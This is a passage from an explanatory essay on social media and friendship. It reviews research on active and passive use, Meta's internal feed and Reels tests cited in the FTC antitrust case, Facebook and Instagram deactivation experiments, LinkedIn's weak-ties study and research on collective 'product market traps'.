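Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, reviewed 40 survey-based studies and found 36 ways of measuring active and passive use. They counted a result as support for the theory if it went in the predicted direction and had an effect size of at least 0.10 in a one-time survey or 0.05 in a longitudinal one, where 0 means no relationship.

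| Prediction | Results in support |
|---|---|
| Active use goes with higher wellbeing | 22 of 56 |
| Active use goes with less depression or negative mood | 0 of 36 |
| Passive use goes with lower wellbeing | 7 of 46 |
| Passive use goes with more depression or negative mood | 15 of 34 |

Some of the studies classed likes and comments as active use, and just as many classed them as passive. The theory is also unclear about why posting would help, as Valkenburg and colleagues point out. Posting supposedly helps because it attracts supportive replies, but people benefit from those replies by reading them, which is passive use.

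Part of the disagreement is about how large an effect must be to count. Burke and Kraut's coefficient of 0.05 points for directed contact equals about 0.02 standard deviations of closeness, which Valkenburg and colleagues would have classed as "non-existent to very small".

*Are active and passive social media use related to mental health* (Godard and Holtzman, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 141 studies covering about 145,000 people. Most correlations were below 0.10. Online social support was an exception, with a correlation of 0.34 with active use and 0.15 with passive use. Active use was also associated with slightly higher wellbeing but slightly more anxiety, which doesn't fit the theory that active use is good for mental health. These correlations compare different people, so they may show only that people with supportive friends use social media more.

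The link between social media activity and wellbeing often disappears when researchers follow people over time. In *Scrolling, Chatting, and Posting*, Smout, Slade and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,205 Australian adolescents twice, a year apart. In the second survey, those who messaged or called friends every weekday had 40 percent higher odds of high wellbeing than those who usually didn't. But messaging, posting and viewing in the first year did not reliably predict wellbeing in the second.

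Tibbs, Deschênes and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of the Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations*, compared the social media use and distress of 321 young Dutch people with each person's usual levels. This controls for lasting differences between people more completely than Burke and Kraut's equation does. Passive use had no significant effect. Interactive use was associated with less anxiety and depression in only one of the yearly intervals, from 2021 to 2022.

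Other panel studies have found harm from both active and passive use. In one, described in Baylor University's *Social Media's Double-Edged Sword*, loneliness rose with both kinds of use among nearly 7,000 Dutch adults over nine years. The data came from the same national panel that Tibbs and colleagues used, but the participants averaged about 50 years old at the start and the study measured a different outcome.

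In *The Differential Effects of Public and Private Active Social Media Use*, Qiao and Ji (2026) found that public posting was more strongly related to wellbeing than private messaging was among Chinese adolescents, roughly the reverse of what Burke and Kraut's results would suggest. Qiao and Ji surveyed 689 people once and tested another 158 with imagined scenarios, so this is weak evidence about the effects of months of real use.

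Opposite effects can also average out to near zero. Godard, in *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation* (2025), surveyed 495 young adults 21 times in a week. Active use was associated with feeling more connected on social media, and passive use with feeling less connected. Feeling connected was associated with a better mood. The strength of all these relationships varied from person to person.

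This research gives platforms little reason to reward active use as such. It is weaker evidence against Burke and Kraut's narrower claim about written messages from close friends, because few of the later studies tested it. Most used the time people reported spending on broad activities and did not record who wrote to them. Even *Lonely Individuals Show Distinct Patterns of Social Media Engagement* (2025), which tracked German participants' web use for six months, had no data on whether they were reading or interacting.

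### Who took part, and what their feeds contained

Burke worked for Facebook when her studies with Kraut appeared, and the company had an interest in finding that its product was good for people. The finding that likes had no measurable effect does not flatter Facebook, but outsiders cannot easily check the analysis or learn what else the data contained, because the records needed to repeat the work belong to the platforms.

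The participants had also chosen to take part. In the closeness study, they were on average 13.5 years older than a random sample of Facebook users, had about 70 more friends, and were twice as likely to have logged in during the week before the survey. People who had drifted away from Facebook because it didn't help their friendships would rarely have seen the invitation.

Feeds were also different then. In 2011, Burke and Kraut could describe News Feed as a stream of friends' photos, status updates and other activity, so "passive" use mostly meant reading about people one knew. Passive use can now mean spending most of a session on strangers' videos, which these studies barely measured. An older panel in the 2015 review offers a rough comparison. Among 922 Americans whom researchers began surveying in late 2000, depression fell with online communication with friends and family and rose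 with efforts to meet new people online, while using the Internet for entertainment made no clear difference. If watching strangers' videos is similar to using the Internet for entertainment, it may harm friendships mainly by taking time away from them. A panel can detect this only if it also measures what people would otherwise have done.

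## Randomized tests run by platforms

Platforms can change the feed for randomly chosen people and compare them with people whose feed stayed the same, which Burke and Kraut could not do with their panels. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a clear difference between them later is very likely an effect of the change. Companies run such tests constantly but publish few of them. The most informative ones about friends' posts became public in the antitrust suit against Meta, in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of holding a monopoly in "personal social networking". These tests measured what people did on Facebook and Instagram but not how their friendships fared.

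### More friends' posts, or fewer

In one test, Facebook put 20 percent more friend content in some users' feeds and 20 percent less in others. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the time people spent on Facebook was "virtually unchanged" in both cases.

Instagram tested Reels by withholding it from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout. Users with Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on Instagram than the holdout. They also opened the app over 10 percent more often and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it. Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, testified that nothing else he could think of had ever changed time spent by 48 percent "or anything even close to it". A similar test on Facebook had similar results.

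Feiner's *FTC v. Meta*, a running account of the trial for The Verge, describes another test, from a 2021 presentation whose details Meta kept out of public view. The test led Facebook users to share more original posts, but they spent less time on the app, opened it fewer times a day and scored lower on MSI. The FTC's lawyer suggested that people who had seen all their friends' posts had no reason to come back. Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, suggested instead that users missed content they cared about even more, such as posts from a support group.

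Alison also testified that when people got more friend content, "they visited Facebook less". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the court's account, because visits and minutes are different measures. Someone who opens the app nine times a day for four minutes each time spends as long on it as someone who opens it 12 times for three minutes each time.

The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes further results from Meta's internal documents. It is one side's filing, and it gives few numbers, but some of the quotations point the other way:

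| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Facebook: 20% more friend content | Time virtually unchanged |
| Facebook: 20% less friend content | Time virtually unchanged |
| Facebook: test in the 2021 presentation | Original posting up; time, daily visits and MSI down |
| Facebook: fewer original posts from friends | Visits down |
| Instagram: more content from friends and family | Time, interaction and posting up |
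| Instagram: Reels, compared with a holdout | Time up 48%, visits up over 10%, users about 5% less likely to quit |

The first four rows may not be independent. The court and the FTC cite the same page of one Facebook presentation, so they may sometimes describe different results of the same test.

Alison's testimony and the fourth row together imply that visits fall whether Facebook shows more friends' posts or fewer. That could happen if the feed was already close to the mix that produces the most visits. The Instagram result is harder to reconcile with the others. Friends' posts may have been scarcer on Instagram, which would make each additional one worth more to the people who saw it.

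### What the judge inferred

The FTC argued that Meta had made its apps worse by neglecting the content users valued most. The agency had plenty of survey evidence. In one internal survey, three of the four leading complaints were about friend content. In another document, not seeing posts from enough friends ranked second, after seeing too many ads.

Judge James Boasberg accepted that people ask for more friends' posts in surveys, but he thought their behavior showed a different preference. He cited an earlier case about camera film, in which many consumers said they preferred Kodak but in practice found other brands acceptable. He concluded that people come to Meta's apps for videos an algorithm picks for them, "not marginal posts from marginal friends."

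He also found that users see less from their friends largely because their friends post less. An internal Instagram presentation had described it as "unlikely" that the ranking algorithm caused the decline. He saw no reason for Meta to force videos on people who would rather hear from friends, since Meta wants people to spend as much time as possible on its apps and Reels earned it less money than friends' posts in the short term.

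The judge had to decide whether Meta held monopoly power, and this is a sensible answer to that question. If Facebook users will readily watch videos on TikTok instead, TikTok limits Meta's power, whether or not the videos benefit anyone. But the argument about Meta's motives does little to show whether users are better off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even a well-intentioned company harms its users if it mistakes the time they spend for what they want.

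The comparison with film also has limits. People buy a roll of film deliberately and bear most of the consequences themselves. They may watch one more video without deciding to, and doing so can also affect a friend who was hoping for a reply.

The FTC announced in January 2026 that it was appealing the ruling (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). The court had not scheduled oral argument by late August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. In early October the FTC was still pressing to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

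Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* that one of the FTC's main arguments is that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly in 2020, when the agency sued, and not at the time of the trial. If the appeals court agrees, the Reels tests will presumably matter less, because Reels was new to Instagram in 2020 and had not yet reached Facebook.

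Another objection relevant to welfare comes from the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), which accuses the judge of the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 case about the wrapping material. If a monopolist has already raised its price as far as is profitable, any further increase will drive customers to inferior substitutes. A court that looks only at those customers will wrongly conclude that the substitutes were good competition all along.

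Something similar may be true of friends' posts. The people in Meta's tests were choosing between videos and whatever their friends still posted. By then, the feed had for years influenced whom they added, who posted and who got replies. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of what they would do on a network where friends still posted often.

### What unchanged time can mean

It takes a lot to change how long people spend on Facebook. Facebook withholds all ads from a small group of users, and they spend only 7 percent more time on the platform. Yet in one Instagram survey, the top two complaints were both about seeing too many ads. Boasberg concluded that people mind ads only slightly, which is supported by the fact that fewer than 0.01 percent of European users have paid for ad-free versions. Another possible explanation is that the time people spend depends only weakly on how much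 they like what they see. Either way, a modest change in friends' posts would probably not have a large effect on time spent.

The change was probably very small. If friends wrote 15 of every 100 posts in the feed, about the most they write now, a 20 percent increase would raise that to 18.

There is another reason to expect a flat result. Boasberg himself found that Meta tunes its algorithms with the aim of keeping people on its apps. If it does this well, the mix of posts will already be near the one that maximizes time, and small changes in either direction will make little difference. Let f be the number of friends' posts per 100, and suppose that

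minutes a day = 50 − 0.02 × (f − 15)²

value to the user = 50 − 0.02 × (f − 30)²

These formulas are invented, and the units of value are arbitrary. They give:

| Friends' posts per 100 | Minutes a day | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 49.8 | 43.5 |
| 15 | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| 18 | 49.8 | 47.1 |

Raising or lowering the share of friends' posts by 20 percent reduces the user's time on the platform by about 11 seconds a day, which most analysts would call no change. But the increase makes the user better off, and the reduction makes the user worse off. If value to the user peaked at five friends' posts per 100 instead of 30, the increase would do harm, but time on the platform would be exactly the same, so the test can't show whether the increase helps or harms the user.

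The judge's comparison with Reels is also uneven, because one test changed friend content by a fifth and the other removed Reels completely. A test comparable to the Reels holdout would show a group of users no posts from friends. Meta's documents give some idea of what might happen. One describes content from friends and family as "essential" to both the number of visits and how far people scroll. According to the FTC's economic expert, fewer than 1 percent of American Facebook users in 2022 used the app only for Reels, and fewer than 1 percent had no friends on it. However, having friends on Facebook does not prove that people come to see them.

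A 20 percent increase in friend content may not have given users what they wanted. According to one internal document, people see posts from fewer different friends than they would like. If the additional posts came from the same few friends who already filled the feed, that problem would remain. Similarly, Eslami and colleagues found that FeedVis users objected more to Facebook's choice of friends than to its choice of posts.

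### Spillover between friends

An ordinary test also has a weakness for studying friendship, because it assumes that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which feed other users get. The replies a person receives depend on their friends' feeds, which affect whether those friends see the post. Researchers call the effect of treating one user on other users spillover.

Suppose a woman with 100 friends posts about starting a new job. Normally 40 of them see such a post, and one in 20 of those comments, so she gets two comments. Now suppose that a platform makes friends' posts 20 percent more likely to appear:

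| Who gets the new feed | Friends who see her post | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 2 |
| 1% of users | 40.08 | 2.004 |
| Everyone | 48 | 2.4 |

In the test on 1 percent of users, only about one of her friends has the new feed, so her friends overall see only slightly more of her. She gets that tiny increase whether or not she is in the test herself, so comparing the two groups of users would not reveal it. The test measures the effect of seeing more of one's friends without being seen more by them. It would therefore miss the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each person prefers videos but both gain from being seen.

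More comments might also encourage her to post again, which would give her friends more to see. If every 10 percent increase in the friends' posts people see leads them to write 3 percent more, an initial 20 percent increase eventually grows to 20 / (1 − 0.3), or about 29 percent. The 3 percent is invented, but Meta believed in the mechanism. In its documents, Meta credited friends' original posts with "network value" in addition to their value to the viewer, and called them the "main lever for original posting".

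This complicates the finding that friends simply post less. Boasberg attributed the change to several causes that have little to do with ranking, including the spread of smartphones, the appeal of group chats and a growing reluctance to post publicly. These surely matter, but people may also post less because fewer friends see and answer their posts, in which case ranking is one cause of the decline. The Instagram presentation he cited described ranking as an unlikely cause of the drop in friends' share of the feed, but it also reported that experiments boosting content from friends and family increased posting.

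A shortage limits how many friends' posts there are, but it also doesn't explain why they are hard to find, because Facebook decides how far apart to place them. Alison testified that someone who wanted to see all of their friends' posts in the regular feed might have to scroll through 10,000 posts to find 10 or 20 new ones. A person could read 20 posts in a few minutes if Facebook put them first.

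Spillover could also reduce the benefit to friends. If everyone got more friends' posts and visited less often as a result, fewer people would see any given post. In the example, the gain disappears if visits fall by a sixth, since 48 × 5/6 = 40. Meta's tests seem to have found smaller effects than this, at least on time spent, but a platform can't rule out this kind of spillover without a different kind of test.

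A platform could randomly assign whole groups of friends, changing the feed for some groups and leaving it the same for others. Towns or universities might work as groups. Countries would keep most friendships within a single group, since 82 percent of American Facebook users' friends were also in the United States in 2022, but there are too few similar countries for a precise comparison. The researchers would have to measure how many replies people received and how supported they felt, as well as how long they stayed on the platform.

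### The case for trusting behavior

Meta's best evidence that Reels made Instagram more worthwhile is that users with Reels opened the app more and quit less. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people who foresee that an app will waste their time stop opening it, so at least some of these users probably found Instagram more worthwhile. Time spent is weaker evidence. The figures imply that visits became roughly a third longer, but that could be simply because the content was hard to put down.

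Competition weakens this argument somewhat. People in the holdout who wanted short videos could watch them on TikTok, so the test partly measured how well Instagram kept its users rather than whether short videos made their lives better.

The 2021 test is a different problem for anyone who favors more friend content, because MSI, which was supposed to reward contact between people, fell along with time spent. Comments in groups count toward MSI, so support groups like Alison's are a plausible explanation for the drop. Someone with a rare illness may find better company in a group of strangers who share it than in most of their Facebook friends.

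Alison also had a reason to doubt that people want more from "friends" in general. According to Feiner, he testified that he did not care about some of his own Facebook friends, such as people he had met once at a party or last seen three decades ago. An internal email discussion likewise described many users' friend lists as "stale". A test that adds posts by such people may fail even if users badly want to hear from a few others. This is a good defense of Meta's decision not to show more friend content indiscriminately, but a weak defense of showing less from the friends who matter.

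Perhaps the strongest reply is that people now keep up with their close friends in group chats. If so, a feed of strangers' videos does those friendships little harm, and may even help by giving people something to send. Meta executives described Reels as a "conversation starter" among friends. The tests in the trial record measured posting and viewing, so they can't show whether people who saw more Reels messaged their friends more or less. Meta could find out by comparing how much friends message each other in the holdout and in the rest of Instagram.

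Facebook has since added a tab that shows only friends' posts. Boasberg suggested during the trial that the tab might let Facebook reduce friends' posts in the main feed still further, by telling anyone who complained to use the tab. It could also provide better evidence of what people want, because opening it is a more deliberate choice than watching whatever comes next. Heavy use would be strong evidence that people want to see their friends' posts. Light use would be weaker evidence that they don't, since many people never leave the screen an app opens on.

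### Feeds without ranking

Turning off ranking did not bring friends' posts back to the feed in one Facebook test. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) describes a leaked account of the test, in which Facebook all but switched off ranking for 0.05 percent of users in February 2018. Engagement dropped, content from Groups rose and people saw more ads, according to the summary of Kantrowitz's report in Techmeme's *Docs* (2021).

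Groups rose because a chronological feed gives every post a place, so a cooking group that posts 40 times a day takes up far more of the feed than a friend who posts once a week. The additional ad views may mean that people had to scroll further to find anything they liked. If so, the company had more ad views to sell because the feed got worse.

ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* summarizes a Washington Post article on at least two such tests, from which Facebook's researchers apparently concluded that users were better off with a ranked feed than a chronological one. The conclusion is believable, but there are other options. A feed ranked by closeness, for example, would avoid the problem with the cooking group.

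Facebook apparently asked people in one test what they thought. The directory of leaked documents by Cameron and colleagues lists one called "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", about an experiment that looked at users' overall response after the company adjusted MSI. The directory does not give the answers, which would be useful because a holdout in which people both use the feed and judge it could show whether engagement and satisfaction rise and fall together.

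### Fewer notifications

The length of a test can determine its result. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes data scientists at Facebook who sent some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. These users used Facebook less at first but seemed more satisfied. The team suspected that satisfaction would eventually increase use, so it ran the experiment for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end the people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others.

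The team's explanation is that people who were interrupted less began opening the app more often on their own. Suppose someone visits eight times a day, three times because of a notification and five times unprompted. With fewer notifications, the prompted visits fall to one, and the total drops by a quarter, to six. If unprompted visits then rise to 7.5 over the year, the total reaches 8.5. Based on its data, a company that ended the test after a month would have gone back to sending more notifications.

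The quoted account does not give the size of the gain, and one experiment with notifications does not show that tests of friend content would reverse in the same way. But there is reason to expect slow effects there too, because friendships in Roberts and Dunbar's study faded over many months, and someone who starts getting more replies will not become a regular poster right away. How much the 20 percent tests can prove depends heavily on how long they ran, which the court's opinion does not give.

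As described earlier, Instagram withheld daily digests of stories at random, in work that Meta published in 2022. This avoided another common mistake, which is to treat a click as the cause of a visit that would have happened anyway. The same method could answer a question about friends, namely whether the people whose stories a digest lists get fewer viewers or replies when it is withheld. Instagram instead measured whether the recipient was active on Instagram, and an active recipient may have spent the whole visit watching Reels.

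### Weak ties and jobs

LinkedIn, a professional network, is a rare example of a platform whose tests have been linked to an outcome in people's lives, in this case new jobs. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues analyzed LinkedIn's experiments on "People You May Know", which recommends new connections. Different versions of its algorithm led members to add more weak ties, more strong ties, or more or fewer ties overall. The experiments involved over 20 million people between 2015 and 2019, who created about two billion ties and moved into 600,000 new jobs.

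The researchers measured tie strength in two ways. One was how often two people exchanged messages. The other was the share of their connections that they had in common:

strength = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

Here M is the number of mutual connections, and D₁ and D₂ are the two people's total connections. Two members with 200 connections each and 20 in common have a strength of 20/378, or about 0.05. If they have only one in common, the strength is 1/397, or about 0.003.

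LinkedIn could not observe one member telling another about a vacancy, so as a proxy, the researchers counted a job as passing through a tie if one person joined a company where the other had reported working at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. Some of these people would have found the job without the connection. Random assignment deals with much of this problem, because it should affect who finds work only through its effect on members' connections.

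To estimate how weak ties affect job moves, the researchers used only the differences in ties that the experiments had caused. In a simplified example, members who got one version of the algorithm on average added 0.2 more weak ties and made 0.0004 more job moves than members who got another. If nothing else differed, each extra weak tie led to 0.0004 / 0.2 = 0.002 job moves, or one for every 500 ties. The real analysis also had to separate the effects of weak and strong ties, which was possible because the versions affected the two kinds differently.

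The results largely supported Granovetter. Weaker ties led to more job moves, but only up to a point when tie strength was measured by mutual connections. On that measure, moderately weak ties were the most useful, and people with almost no connections in common helped less. The weakest ties were the most useful when strength was measured by messages. Strong ties did more for people in less digital industries.

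Earlier studies without random assignment had found that strong ties were more valuable for finding jobs, a result known as the "paradox of weak ties". MIT News quotes Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, as saying that the experiment provides evidence in the opposite direction. Patterns in non-experimental network data can therefore be misleading even when the data set is very large, which is a reason for caution about the correlations between Facebook contact and closeness.

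The findings support the earlier worry that a feed favoring people with many mutual friends will hide some useful contacts. However, the experiments were about new connections, not whose posts people see. Someone who gets a job through LinkedIn may also take one that another applicant would otherwise have gotten, so many job moves through weak ties do not necessarily mean a large gain for everyone.

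LinkedIn could do this research because its members list their employers and start dates. Nobody keeps a similar public record of who called when a parent died, or which old friend offered a spare room. A platform that wanted to test how its feed affects this kind of help would have to survey both friends for long enough that some of them had needed it.

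## Experiments in which people leave or limit social media

Outside researchers can rarely change a platform's feed, but they can pay people to stay away from it. In a deactivation experiment, they recruit users of an app and pay a randomly chosen group to switch off their accounts for a few weeks. They pay the others to use the app as usual, or to leave for a much shorter time, and compare the two groups' moods and habits. In some experiments, researchers pay people to cut back instead. Unlike Meta's tests of friend content, which recorded only what people did on its apps, these experiments can also record how people feel and what they do with the time they free up.

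They take away far more than a ranking system, though. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses strangers' videos, advertisements and political arguments, but also the photos of a nephew's first day at school. An invented example, in standard deviations (SD, a unit of spread that lets effects on different scales be compared), shows the difficulty:

| Effect on mood | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
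| Losing friends' posts | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Losing everything else in the feed | +0.07 | 0 |
| Doing something else with the time | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Total, which the experiment measures | +0.06 | +0.06 |

In the first case, a feed of only friends' posts would be better than no Facebook, and in the second it would be worse. The experiment would have the same result in both cases. It can show whether people feel better without the app, but it cannot isolate the effect of ranking or the value of hearing from friends.

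### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Among 1,637 participants, deactivation improved an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 SD. People who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and being with friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views.

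The extra time with friends and family suggests that Facebook was displacing some contact in person. But people who leave Facebook probably see more of those who live nearby, while people in Vitak's survey credited Facebook most with maintaining their distant friendships. Someone who leaves for a month could therefore have two more dinners with a neighbor but hear no news of a cousin in Australia, and a count of hours spent with friends would miss that lost contact.

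Participants still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended, and they valued it less than before. They may have learned that they missed it less than they expected, or lost the habit.

### The 2020 election study

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with a larger team and Meta's cooperation. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. They offered $150 to a random 27 percent of participants to stay off the app for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the study measures the effect of five additional weeks. Participants lost access to their friends' posts on the app but could still message their friends on Messenger and WhatsApp.

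Before and after, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into an index:

| Improvement, in SD | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Index of emotional state | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |

These figures are adjusted for people who broke the agreement. On a typical day, 15 to 20 percent of the people paid to stay away used the app, compared with about 90 percent of the control group. To estimate the effect of leaving completely, the researchers essentially divided the difference between the groups by the share of use that the payment eliminated. On Facebook that share was 0.871, so an estimate of 0.060 on the index corresponds to a difference of about 0.052 between the groups as a whole.

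The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is weaker because it no longer met the researchers' own threshold once they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political.

Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The average improvement across both apps is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they had felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", with everyone else's answers unchanged. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook did a little over a fifth as much. Even a modest benefit per person could matter across a population of hundreds of millions.

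Some groups may have improved more than the average. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while on Facebook the gains were larger among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the subgroup results are less reliable than the main ones. Heavy users did not gain significantly more than light users, which is surprising if time on the app causes the harm.

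Less than one percent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and participants had agreed to leave for $25 a week. A grandmother who follows her grandchildren on Facebook might refuse that offer, so people who would lose the most by leaving were probably underrepresented. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the apps' regular users on traits such as education and political party, but they could not weight it by how much people depended on the app for contact with friends.

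The study also bears on the panel research. Allcott and colleagues used the same data to estimate the effect of social media without random assignment, first by comparing people who used it different amounts and then by following changes within the same person. Both methods gave estimates that erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Burke and Kraut asked a narrower question, about messages from particular people, but their estimates rest on similar assumptions.

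Several of the researchers worked for Meta. Under the project's terms, the academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

### Project Mercury

Meta had also studied deactivation privately in 2020. The study became public in November 2025 through court filings in a lawsuit that US school districts had brought against Meta and other platforms. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on the research, under the code name Project Mercury. Internal documents reported that "people who stopped using Facebook for a week" felt less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. (An earlier version of the news story, in The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of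 Facebook, Instagram* (2025), has participants leaving Instagram as well.)

The plaintiffs allege that Meta then ended the project, kept the results to itself and misled Congress about what it knew. According to the filings, Meta decided that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, but at least one employee disagreed, writing in a message quoted by Firstpost that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison."

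Meta denies that it stopped the work to bury the findings, TechCentral.ie (2025) reports. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, implied that the study was flawed and that the company was disappointed because the study failed to overcome "expectation effects", according to Fast Company. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and so report that they do, whatever Facebook's real effect.

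Participants' expectations are a serious objection to every experiment in this section, because researchers cannot hide from people that their account is off. The effects are small enough for expectations to explain them. If 4 in 100 people in the election study moved their answers up one step because they thought they ought to feel better, that would account for the entire average improvement. The election study reduced the problem by having the control group deactivate for a week too, so that everyone felt part of a study about leaving, but only the treatment group knew it had been away for six weeks.

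Participants in the 2018 experiment kept using Facebook less after the payments stopped, which is harder to attribute to expectations. People who had only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear would have had little reason to do this. Expectations are also a weak reason for keeping a study private, since Meta could have published the results along with its doubts about them.

The finding about loneliness matters because the election study did not measure it. If reading friends' posts were an important way of feeling connected, people should feel lonelier when they stop. But a week may be too short to tell, since someone who misses a week of a friend's news can catch up in a few minutes, and the friend may not notice the absence. Without the size of the effect, the Mercury result adds little to the published experiments except agreement on the direction.

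### Where the time went

Leaving an app can help a friendship only if some of the freed time or attention goes to friends. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, measured what people do with that time. The researchers worked for Meta in the antitrust suit and presented some of the research there, although they state that Meta did not pay for the paper. Their results support Meta's argument in the suit that its apps compete with many other ways of passing the time.

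In June 2023, researchers offered half of 3,500 Facebook users $4 for each hour they cut from their Facebook use. They made the same offer for Instagram to half of a separate group of 2,768 people. The offers lasted four weeks, and an app on each participant's Android phone recorded how long they spent on every other app. The people paid to cut back on Facebook spent about 30 minutes a day on it, compared with 80 in the control group. For Instagram, the figures were 17 and 51 minutes.

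Goodman and colleagues then weighted the samples to resemble Meta's users and left out the first week. On that basis, the payments reduced Facebook use by 56 minutes a day and Instagram use by 35. The time went to:

| Destination | Time from Facebook | Time from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 39% | 29% |
| Other social networking apps (Snapchat and Meta's other app) | 6% | 16% |
| All other apps on the phone | 55% | 55% |

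The researchers calculated "offline" time by subtracting phone use from the whole day, so it includes television, laptops and sleep as well as dinner with friends. The Instagram figure is equivalent to about 10 minutes a day, but the data are compatible with anything from zero to 21 minutes.

The election study found a smaller shift to offline activities than the 2018 experiment did. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes, about a quarter of the time saved. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The pandemic may explain some of the difference between the studies, because there was less to do away from home in the autumn of 2020. The 2018 experiment also relied on people's own estimates of their time.

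These results make it unlikely that seeing friends more explains much of the 2020 improvement in mood. On average, people who left Instagram gained no offline time. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the improvement mostly reflects how using Facebook or Instagram differs from using the apps that replaced them.

People could also have replaced friends' posts with direct messages. In the Facebook experiment by Goodman and colleagues, time on texting and email apps rose by about 3 minutes a day, and time on Messenger did not clearly change. In the Instagram experiment, texting and email did not increase, and use of Messenger fell slightly. The 3 minutes are better compared with the time spent on friends' posts than with the full 56 minutes, most of which had not been contact with friends. The figures in the antitrust ruling suggest that friends' content took up about a fifth of Facebook time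 in 2023, or 11 of the 56 minutes. Three minutes spent writing to a friend could well be worth more to both people than 11 minutes of looking at posts.

The tracking app could not identify who participants were texting with, and it counted visits as offline time, along with sleep. None of these experiments surveyed the participants' friends.

### What people would pay to keep an app

Economists measure the value of something to its users by consumer surplus, which is the most they would pay for it minus what they do pay. Goodman and colleagues estimated it from the response to the $4 offer. Facebook users averaged about 75 minutes a day by Meta's records, and the offer cut that by 56. If each additional dollar has the same effect, then:

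minutes a day = 75 − 14 × (dollars per hour)

Facebook use reaches zero at a price of about $5.40 an hour. The first minutes of use each day are worth up to that rate and the last are worth almost nothing, so the average value is half that rate. The surplus is ½ × 1.25 hours × $5.40, or $3.37 a day, compared with $2.10 a day for Instagram. Over four weeks, that comes to $94 for Facebook and $59 for Instagram.

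Other experiments have produced similar values for Facebook, but the straight line is a strong assumption for time spent on friendships. People who cut back presumably gave up the least valuable minutes first. The 19 minutes they would still use at $4 an hour, according to the formula, may include time spent on a sister's photos, and the payments were too small to show what those minutes are worth. If ten of them were worth $30 an hour rather than the formula's $5 or so, the daily surplus would more than double, to about $7.50. Goodman and colleagues support the straight line with a test in which Facebook showed people different numbers of ads, but the ads changed use by less than 4 minutes a day.

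There are several possible reasons why people would want $94 to give up Facebook for four weeks when they would feel slightly better without it. They may misjudge how they would feel, as the lower valuations after the 2018 experiment suggest. They may also want things from Facebook that do little for their mood, such as knowing that a friend has had a baby. Or they may lose out by leaving mainly because everyone else is staying.

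### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested the last explanation with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram by themselves. They then asked whether students would prefer to keep things as they were or have the researchers deactivate their classmates' accounts and their own for four weeks, and how much they would pay for that. Bursztyn describes this second choice in Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can’t* (2023).

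The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the average values for four weeks of TikTok:

| Situation | Value of TikTok |
|---|---|
| The student's network stays as it is | $55 |
| The network is smaller | $39 |
| The whole campus leaves together (users' valuation) | −$24 |
| The same, including the valuations of nonusers | −$43 |

A user would want $55 to leave while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. (UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) gives $59 and $28, which come from an earlier version of the study.) Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They found that Instagram, too, had a positive value by the standard measure but a negative one once they counted the harm to non-users.

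The values imply how much of the trap comes from other people. Let a campus without TikTok be worth 0, and treat the smaller network as one that hardly any classmates use. The averages then give:

| | Classmates use TikTok | Classmates do not |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses it | −$24 | $39 |
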